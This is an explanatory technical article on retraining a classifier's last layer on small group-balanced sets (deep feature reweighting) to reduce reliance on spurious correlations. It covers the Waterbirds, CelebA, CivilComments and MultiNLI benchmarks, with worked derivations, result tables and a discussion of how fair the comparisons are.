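# Retraining the last layer on small group-balanced sets to correct spurious correlations

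## What is a spurious correlation, and how is its harm measured?

A spurious correlation is a pattern in training data that helps predict the right answer there but is irrelevant to what the answer means. If most photographs of camels show desert and most photographs of cows show grass, a program that relies on the ground can tell the two animals apart fairly well, but it will fail on a cow standing in sand. Real datasets contain many such patterns, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives several examples. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench show an angler holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to the hospital that took the scan.

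Some remedies replace only the final layer of the trained network. The best known is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the new layer on a small held-out set where the misleading cue no longer predicts the answer.

### Classifiers, features and groups

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, the embedding. For ResNet-50, the image network behind most of the results below, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class $y$ it multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

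$$s_y(x) = w_y^\top \phi(x) + b_y$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score.

Ordinary training adjusts both parts together so as to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for giving the correct class too little probability:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the whole network and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and the base model is the network it produces, with its original last layer.

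The average loss does not distinguish a feature that belongs to the class from one that merely accompanies it. In a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, the bird is a core feature of the class "waterbird", while the lake is a spurious feature because it predicts the class in the training photographs but is irrelevant to what a waterbird is. An embedding can contain information about both, and the weights in the last layer determine how much each affects the prediction.

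To measure the harm, researchers divide the data into groups. Each group contains the examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Minority groups are the rare ones, usually those where the correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land. A group label, which records an example's group, takes more work to produce than a class label because someone has to know what the spurious feature is and annotate it too.

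Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy over the set of groups $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\right]$$

Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data, so a group that makes up 1% of the data can change the average by at most one percentage point.

### The four standard benchmarks

Most of the research uses the same four datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

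The other three datasets consist of ordinary photographs or text, not composite images. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which a classifier must sort by whether the person has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, since 24% of the women in the training set are blond and only 2% of the men. CivilComments contains comments from online forums, which a classifier must sort into toxic and non-toxic. The spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, and the correlation is much weaker than in the image datasets: about 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest. In MultiNLI, a classifier must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Three quarters of the training pairs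 with such a word are contradictions.

The counts below come from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*.

| Benchmark | Class | Spurious feature | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,498 | 467 |
| | landbird | water background | 184 | 466 |
| | waterbird | land background | 56 | 133 |
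| | waterbird | water background | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,874 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 182 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity mentioned | 148,186 | 25,159 |
| | non-toxic | identity mentioned | 90,337 | 14,966 |
| | toxic | no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 2,111 |
| | toxic | identity mentioned | 17,784 | 2,944 |
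| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 4,634 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 613 |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 797 |

The original papers disagree about which Waterbirds groups the training counts belong to. Kirichenko and colleagues list the four counts in the wrong order, so the 3,498 landbirds on land appear as waterbirds on water. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) also swaps the two classes in its table. The dataset's creators give 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest group, which agrees with the table above.

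### A high average with a failing group

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends little on the minority groups. On data with the training proportions, a classifier that uses only the background would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 95.0%. It would misclassify every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy (WGA) would be zero.

Trained networks are less extreme, but the gap is still large. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report the test accuracy of an ERM model group by group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training counts, those four figures average

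$$\frac{3498 \times 99.3 + 184 \times 73.3 + 56 \times 72.6 + 1057 \times 96.3}{4795} \approx 97.3\%$$

A model with an average accuracy of 97.3% can still get more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong. That average weights each group by its share of the training data. An unweighted average over the Waterbirds test images would be about 86%, because half of the test birds in each class stand on the "wrong" background. Sagawa and colleagues reweight their test averages to the training proportions because of this difference, and readers comparing average accuracies between papers should check whether both did so.

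The failure may not appear during training. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM models until they correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On test data, the same models had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The models had fitted the minority training examples but often misclassified new examples from the same groups.

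The group with the lowest accuracy is often, but not always, the smallest. On MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation word, where the ERM model of Liu and colleagues scored 80.4%. Its lowest accuracy was 67.9%, on pairs with a negation word that are neither entailment nor contradiction.

### Properties of the benchmarks that affect later results

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds validation and test sets contain equally many land and water backgrounds within each class, as the validation column above shows. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because a random split would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. Since the background gives no information about the class in these images, LaBonte and colleagues warn that a method that trains on validation data can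 improve its results on Waterbirds without explicitly balancing the groups. The validation sets of the other three benchmarks are about as skewed as their training sets. In CelebA, for example, blond men make up 0.9% of both.

Some of the Waterbirds labels are wrong. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports landbirds labeled "waterbird", and also images whose background photograph already had another bird in it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces the label errors to the script that built the dataset. The script searched for the names of water species anywhere in each bird's species name, so it matched "Tern" in "Western" and labeled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Correcting the matching lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%.

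It is hard to say how much the label errors affect scores. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues got a WGA of 80.8% from ERM on their corrected version and compared it with the 60% reported in 2019. The labels cannot explain all of that difference, because Liu and colleagues had already reached 72.6% with ERM on the uncorrected images, and Idrissi and colleagues 85.5%, by tuning the training settings for WGA on the validation set. Most later work keeps the faulty labels so that its results stay comparable with older ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) also keeps them.

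CivilComments has two scoring schemes. One merges all identities into a single yes-or-no feature, which gives the four groups in the table. The other keeps eight identities separate (male, female, LGBTQ, Black, White, Christian, Muslim and other religion) and pairs each with toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Scores under the two schemes are not comparable, because merging the identities can average away a low accuracy on comments about one of them. The 16-group score will therefore usually be lower. For group DRO, a method described below, Liu and colleagues report 69.9% on 16 groups, while LaBonte and colleagues list 80.4% on four. That gap is not evidence of progress, though differences in training may explain part of it.

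The benchmarks also may not all measure the same thing. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, estimated how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compared how well each predicted the worst test group. The log of the ratio was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments. For MultiNLI it was −0.15, so the reweighted model did slightly worse than the ERM model on the group that reweighting was meant to help. MultiNLI also failed their test of whether benchmarks of similar difficulty rank methods similarly. A poor result on MultiNLI is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a poor result on CelebA.

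### Three methods for comparison

Several remedies for spurious correlations existed before deep feature reweighting. Three of them recur as points of comparison, and all three train the whole network.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

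where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. During training the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so every training example needs a group label. It also needs strong regularisation, that is, some restraint which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly, since a network with zero loss everywhere already minimises both the worst-group loss and the average. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, group DRO with ordinary settings scored the same 41.1% as ERM, and a much heavier penalty on large weights brought it to 86.7%.

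Just Train Twice (JTT) does not use group labels on the training set. It trains a first model by ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model that counts those examples several times. The early mistakes should fall mostly on minority groups. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training set. JTT still needs group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. When it was tuned for average accuracy instead of WGA, its WGA on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

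Group subsampling is the simplest of the three. It discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains on the rest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 images, 56 from each of the four groups, yet Idrissi and colleagues reached a WGA of 89.1% using this method with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

The ranking of these methods depends a lot on how carefully the experimenter tunes ERM. Liu and colleagues calculated that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the four benchmarks. Idrissi and colleagues then tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each five times and picked the best by validation WGA. ERM averaged 73.5% over the four benchmarks, JTT 74.1%, group subsampling 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%, so most of JTT's advantage over ERM disappeared. Group DRO's lead over subsampling came from MultiNLI, where it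 was about nine points ahead. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, every method, including ERM, lost at least ten points, so even the methods that train without group labels needed some for validation.

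## How is the last layer retrained, and how well does it work?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the feature extractor of an ERM model and retrains only the last layer, using data in which every group is equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that this should be enough because ERM already learns useful features, and the last layer determines how much each feature counts towards each class.

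### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced data from the validation set of each benchmark, where group labels are available. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, however unequal its groups are. This step needs class labels but no group labels.
2. Pass every validation and test example through the feature extractor once, and save the embeddings.
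3. Standardise the embeddings. From each number in the embedding, subtract its mean over the reweighting data, then divide by its standard deviation.
4. Keep every validation example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. Together these form the reweighting set.
5. Fit a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) on the reweighting set, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
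6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. To choose it, Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fitted the new layer on one half at each of seven strengths, and picked the strength that gave the highest WGA on the other half. They then refitted the layer on the whole validation set at that strength.

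The reweighting sets are small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each of the ten draws contains 4 × 133 = 532 images. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, has 182 images, so a draw contains 728 of the 19,867 images. The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups has 613 validation pairs, so a draw contains 3,678 pairs. The 16 groups in CivilComments overlap, so Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contains it before balancing.

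The finished model is an ordinary network of the same size as before, because the standardisation can be absorbed into the new weights. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations from step 3, and the divisions below apply to each number separately, then

$$w^\top\,\frac{\phi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}+b \;=\; \left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right)^{\!\top}\phi(x)\;+\;\left(b-w^\top\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

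The right-hand side is a linear layer applied to the original embedding.

Retraining the last layer also takes little compute, because the rest of the network runs only once per example. Kirichenko and colleagues report that, with the embeddings saved, refitting the last layer on 1.2 million images took minutes on a single GPU. Group DRO requires training the whole network again for every combination of settings tried.

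### The objective and the L1 penalty

Suppose there are two classes, written as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Let $z_i$ be the standardised embedding of example $i$, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $B$ be one balanced draw. The new layer minimises

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \sum_{i\in B}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)\;+\;\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

The first sum is the logistic loss, which is small when the score $w^\top z_i+b$ is large and has the same sign as the class. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. A small $C$ means a strong penalty, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values, from 1 down to 0.01. With three classes, as in MultiNLI, each class has its own weight vector and the cross-entropy loss replaces the first sum. Group labels do not appear in the objective and matter only because they determine which examples are in $B$.

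The penalty is there because the layer has many more weights than examples, with 2,048 weights and only 532 images on Waterbirds. A linear classifier of this size can almost always classify every image in the reweighting set correctly, even if the labels are random. The logistic loss alone then has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss further. Many classifiers fit the data perfectly, and some rely on features that correlate with the class only by chance. If none of the 2,048 features were related to the class, about 100 would still correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level.

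An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows when this happens. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the fitted layer gives to the wrong class for example $i$. At the minimum, every feature $j$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\sum_{i\in B} y_i\,p_i\,z_{ij}\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{C}$$

and the two sides are equal for every feature with a non-zero weight. The sum on the left measures how strongly feature $j$ is associated with the class, counting mostly the examples that the layer still finds difficult. If that association is weaker than $1/C$, the feature gets no weight at all. In a balanced draw the background is unrelated to the class, so a feature that records only the background should usually fall below the threshold. A penalty on the squares of the weights (an L2 penalty) would make such a weight smaller but would rarely make it zero, because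 the slope of $w_j^2$ vanishes as $w_j$ approaches zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues chose an L1 penalty so that the layer could drop irrelevant features when data are scarce. In an experiment with tens of thousands of reweighting images, they used an L2 penalty instead.

### A worked example with two features

A two-feature example shows what the refit changes and its drawbacks. The class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature $c$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, so it is informative but noisy. The spurious feature $a$ is also +1 or −1, and it equals $y$ in 95% of the training examples. The two features are independent given the class.

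With plenty of data, logistic regression learns the true log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of class +1 divided by the probability of class −1. Because the features are independent given the class, each contributes its own term. The term for the core feature is

$$\log\frac{e^{-(c-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(c+1)^2/2}}=\frac{(c+1)^2-(c-1)^2}{2}=2c$$

For the spurious feature, when $a=+1$, the term is

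$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\log 19\approx 2.94$$

and when $a=-1$ it is −2.94. The classifier therefore predicts class +1 whenever

$$2c+2.94\,a>0$$

Take an example of class +1, so that $c = 1 + Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. In the majority, $a=+1$ and the prediction is right if $c>-1.47$, that is, if $Z>-2.47$. The probability of that is 99.3%. In the minority, $a=-1$ and the prediction is right only if $c>1.47$, or $Z>0.47$, which has a probability of 31.8%. Class −1 gives the same figures by symmetry. The average accuracy is

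$$0.95\times 99.3\%+0.05\times 31.8\%\approx 96.0\%$$

Refitting the classifier on balanced data, where $a$ equals $y$ half of the time, leaves the core term at $2c$, because the distribution of $c$ within each class does not change. The spurious term becomes $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$. The new classifier predicts +1 whenever $c>0$, so it is right with probability $P(Z>-1)=84.1\%$ in every group.

| | Share of training data | Trained on original data: $2c+2.94a$ | Refitted on balanced data: $2c$ |
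|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority ($a=y$) | 95% | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Minority ($a\neq y$) | 5% | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| Average, weighted by training share | | 96.0% | 84.1% |

WGA rises by 52 points, but average accuracy falls by 12. The fall is unavoidable here because $2c+2.94a$ is the most accurate rule possible on data with the training proportions, and any rule that ignores $a$ loses useful information. The rule $2c$ has the highest WGA of any linear rule, since any weight on $a$ raises accuracy for one pair of groups and lowers it for the other. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the correlation will hold where the classifier is used.

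Refitting lowers average accuracy less when the core feature is more informative. If the mean of $c$ is $1.5y$ instead of $y$, the same steps give $3c+2.94a$ on the original data, with 70% accuracy on the minority and 97.9% on average. Refitting on balanced data gives 93.3% in every group, so the average falls by only 4.6 points. These figures happen to be close to the measured results for Waterbirds below.

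Unlike in the example, no single number in a real embedding represents only the bird or only the background, and the refit has to estimate its weights from a few hundred images. Some groups are also harder to classify than others, so equal group sizes do not guarantee the highest possible WGA, although Hill and colleagues note that the result is often close to it.

### Results on the benchmarks in 2022

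Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with ERM and five other methods. Three of these, Just Train Twice, group subsampling and group DRO, appeared in the previous section. Correct-n-Contrast finds likely minority examples much as Just Train Twice does, then trains the network to produce embeddings that depend less on the spurious feature. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the group-labelled validation set to predict the training set's group labels, then trains on the predicted labels.

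The table gives WGA in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The CivilComments scores use the 16-group scheme.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | none | 74.9 (98.1) | 46.9 (95.3) | 55.6 (92.1) | 65.9 (82.8) |
| Just Train Twice | validation set, for tuning | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 69.3 (91.1) | 72.6 (78.6) |
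| Correct-n-Contrast | validation set, for tuning | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) | 68.9 (81.7) | – |
| Group subsampling | training set; validation set for tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | – | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | training set; validation set for tuning | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 69.9 (88.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation set, for training and tuning | 89.0 (92.2) | 89.8 (92.8) | 69.9 (88.2) | 76.6 (79.9) |
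| DFR | validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 70.1 (87.2) | 74.7 (82.1) |

DFR raised WGA over its own base model on all four benchmarks: by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 41.4 on CelebA, 8.8 on MultiNLI and 14.5 on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 3.9, 4.0, 0.7 and 4.9 points respectively. (An appendix table gives the CelebA average as 89.6% instead of 91.3%, which would make that fall 5.7 points.)

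Compared with group DRO, DFR was 1.5 points ahead on Waterbirds and 3.0 points behind on MultiNLI. The two methods differed by 0.6 points on CelebA and 0.2 on CivilComments, less than the standard deviation of DFR over its five runs. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that DFR matches the best available methods, which is fair for three of the benchmarks but generous for MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result may matter less than it seems, because Bell and colleagues found that the benchmark is a doubtful measure of reliance on a spurious feature.

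Small leads in this table deserve little weight, because published scores for the same method vary. For group DRO on Waterbirds, the table lists 91.4%, LaBonte and colleagues list 90.7%, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 86.5%. That spread is more than three times DFR's lead over group DRO, but much smaller than DFR's improvement over ERM.

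LaBonte and colleagues reimplemented DFR in 2023 and obtained similar scores, with a WGA of 92.4% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA and 70.8% on MultiNLI, where the original was about four points higher. Their WGA of 81.8% on CivilComments is the worst of four groups. They state that the original paper also used four groups, but Kirichenko and colleagues describe taking the worst of 16, so the 81.8% is not comparable with the original 70.1%.

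Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested DFR on newer networks that learn from pairs of images and captions. On Waterbirds, with embeddings from CLIP, one such network, an ordinary linear classifier had a WGA of 61.6% and DFR had 91.3%. With SigLIP 2, a more recent network of the same kind, the figures were 67.4% and 92.2%. Average accuracy rose too, from 79.8% to 93.4% with CLIP. This does not contradict the falls in the 2022 table, because Zaazou and Thomas measured the average on a test set with balanced groups, where minority images count for much more.

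DFR no longer has the highest published scores. The *Dual-Branch* comparison lists CPT, a 2024 method that also uses group labels, at 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. The gain over DFR's 2022 score is under one point on Waterbirds but almost four on CelebA. Hill and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that DFR still performs best among methods that retrain only the last layer.

### Whether the comparison is fair

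DFR trains its last layer on group-labelled validation data. Competing methods, except Spread Spurious Attribute, use that data only to choose hyperparameters. DFR needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, but it also trains on examples that group DRO doesn't train on.

The extra data from the validation set matter most on Waterbirds. Group DRO's only examples of waterbirds on land are the 56 in the training set. DFR trains its base model on the same 56 and then its new layer on another 133 from the validation set, so it has more than three times as many examples of the hardest group. The extra data matter much less on CelebA, where the validation set adds only 182 blond men to the 1,387 in the training set.

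Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every method in this literature needs group-labelled data for tuning, even those that do not train on group labels. They argue that someone who has such data should use it to find a better model, not only to choose settings. This is sensible advice for a practitioner, who wants the best classifier the available labels allow. But it does not settle whether DFR is a better algorithm than Just Train Twice, because the two methods did not learn from the same data.

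Spread Spurious Attribute uses the validation labels for both training and tuning, as DFR does. DFR had the higher WGA on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and Spread Spurious Attribute had the higher WGA on CelebA and MultiNLI. Neither method was clearly more accurate when both had the same information, but DFR was much simpler and needed much less computation.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network using only the balanced validation images. It reached a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, 3.6 and 3.9 points below DFR. The balanced images are therefore enough to get most of DFR's advantage over ERM, and the features learned from the full training set add a few more points.

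A variant of DFR avoids the objection by drawing the balanced set from the training data and using the validation set only for tuning. Its WGA was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, below group DRO on both. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reprints these scores as a baseline, so a DFR score of 80.7% on CelebA probably belongs to the variant, not the standard method.

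Researchers still disagree about how to classify DFR. *SAGE* (2026) groups it with group DRO, among methods that train on group labels, and puts Just Train Twice in a separate category. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts DFR and Just Train Twice in the same category, for methods that need group labels on the validation set. Both classifications are accurate, but the choice affects how good DFR looks because it changes which methods DFR is compared with.

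### Which parts of the procedure matter

Most of DFR's improvement over ERM comes from balancing the groups, and the L1 penalty adds a smaller gain. Without the penalty, DFR's WGA was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, which is 12.8 and 39.1 points above ERM, respectively. With the penalty, it was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

The penalty may not have to be L1. LaBonte and colleagues use an L2 penalty of fixed strength and observed similar performance with either kind. However, they trained the layer with many small gradient steps, and they suspect that an L1 penalty does not produce exact zeros when the layer is trained this way. Their comparison shows that a layer can do well without the sparse solutions that Kirichenko and colleagues wanted, but if their suspicion is correct, it does not test those solutions.

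Averaging the weights of three layers, each fitted on a different balanced draw, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 85% for a single layer to 88.6%. Adding more layers helped little. Averaging helps because each draw discards most of the data. One CelebA draw includes only 182 of the 8,535 validation images of women who are not blond, so the fitted layer depends on which 182 are drawn. Because the score is linear in the weights, averaging the layers' weights is the same as averaging their scores, which partly cancels out the random differences between draws.

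Averaging cannot reduce the dependence on the smallest group, because every draw includes the same 182 blond men. It also has less effect on Waterbirds, because the two groups of waterbirds have 133 validation images each, so every draw includes all of them and only the landbirds change.

Instead of subsampling, one can balance the groups by keeping all the data and sampling from each group equally often, which repeats the minority examples many times. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the validation data and obtained a WGA of 89.2% on Waterbirds but only 67.7% on CelebA, against 88.3% for DFR. They call the choice of subsampling "hugely important". LaBonte and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because they also sampled groups equally and reached 87.0% on CelebA. The two experiments also trained the layer differently, and LaBonte and colleagues used a penalty, so some of the 20-point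 deficit on CelebA probably comes from the training details rather than the sampling.

**The base model.** Some earlier methods depend on careful choices during the main training run, such as when to stop. To test whether DFR does too, Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight base models on Waterbirds with different settings and applied DFR to each. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the weight decay (a penalty on large weights throughout the network), the batch size (the number of images per step) and the augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). The table shows each base model's WGA before and after DFR.

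| Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | 74.9 → 92.9 | 73.4 → 90.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | 24.1 → 88.0 | 66.4 → 90.1 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | 71.5 → 91.9 | 76.5 → 89.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | 73.5 → 93.1 | 69.5 → 89.0 |

The base models range from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after DFR they all fall within about five points of each other. The model that started at 24.1% reaches 88.0%. On CelebA, DFR raised four base models from between 40.6% and 46.9% to between 85.6% and 88.3%.

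The base model's WGA is also a poor predictor of WGA after DFR. The best base model in the table, at 76.5%, reaches 89.5% after DFR, and five base models that started below it end up higher. Augmentation seems to be a better predictor, since it improved the final score by two to four points in three of the four rows and lowered it by two in the other. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. All eight networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the table is evidence that DFR is robust to training settings, but not that it works without pretraining.

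### Related work on retraining the last layer

Retraining the last layer was not a new idea in 2022. Kirichenko and colleagues discuss two earlier papers and a concurrent one, all on related problems.

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) deals with datasets where some classes are much rarer than others. One of its methods retrains the last layer on the training data, sampling every class equally often. Another keeps the old layer and learns one scaling factor per class, which multiplies all of that class's weights. Neither method accounts for groups within a class. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied them to spurious correlations, retraining with balanced classes gave a WGA of 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA, and the scaling factors gave 40.0% and 35.6%. The scaling factors could hardly have helped, because scaling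 all of a class's weights equally doesn't change the balance between bird and background.

*Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2020) came closest to DFR. Menon and colleagues corrected poor accuracy on minority groups by retraining the classifier on part of the training data, or by adjusting its decision threshold. DFR differs mainly in using held-out data, which the feature extractor was not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues also added the strong L1 penalty and averaging over several draws, and extended the tests to text.

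Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, independently reached a similar conclusion about ERM at about the same time. They studied domain generalisation, where a model must work on a kind of data that was absent from training, such as images from a new source. They found that ERM's features were good enough if the last layer could be refitted on data from the new domain. They called this refit "cheating", because no such data are available in domain generalisation, and proposed a method that does not need them. With spurious correlations, however, the training data usually contain at least a few examples of every group, so a practitioner can often collect a small balanced set.

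## Does ordinary training learn the features that a new last layer needs?

Refitting the last layer can only work if the embedding already contains the core feature. When an ERM model misclassifies a waterbird on land, the feature extractor may never have learned what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, in which case no set of last-layer weights will help. Alternatively, the embedding may represent the bird well enough, but the last layer may give too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the last layer is usually at fault. In much earlier work, researchers attributed such errors to the features and retrained the whole network.

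Either explanation could account for a low WGA, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart. They can remove the spurious feature from the test images and see whether accuracy recovers. They can also fit a new linear classifier to the embeddings of group-balanced data and measure its accuracy on new examples. This second method is called decoding, and DFR is an instance of it. High decoded accuracy shows that the embedding contains the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use.

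### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on each of several versions of the Waterbirds training set. In the first, half of the birds appear on the background that matches their class. In the second, 95% do, as in the standard dataset. The third has no minority images, so every bird matches its background. The fourth shows the birds alone on plain grey. They tested each model on ordinary images and on birds alone. They then reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the spurious feature.

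The table gives WGA in per cent. When the test images show the core feature alone, there are only two groups, one per class.

| Training images | Classifying birds: ordinary images | Classifying birds: bird alone | Classifying backgrounds: ordinary images | Classifying backgrounds: background alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% matching | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
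| 100% matching (no minority examples) | 38.4 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 92.7 |
| Core feature alone | 75.2 | 95.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

The model trained with no minority examples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on images of birds alone. The 94% is 1.5 points below the result for a model trained on birds alone, even though the background would have been enough to classify every training image correctly. The pattern was almost the same when the task was to classify backgrounds instead of birds. A network trained on that task makes mistakes when the bird is of the type usually seen on the other background, so networks do not always favour backgrounds over objects.

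The model trained on grey images (bottom row) saw no backgrounds during that training, so Waterbirds could not have taught it to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its WGA on ordinary images was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the model trained on the standard mix. Some errors on ordinary images may therefore come from the difficulty of picking out a bird in a cluttered scene rather than from a learned correlation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ordinary images were also unlike the grey ones that the first model was trained on.

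A bigger difficulty is that all of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. It reached a WGA of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network had also trained on Waterbirds. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer and larger image network, the figures were 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. The background experiment is good evidence that ERM on skewed data preserves useful features, but weaker evidence that ERM creates them.

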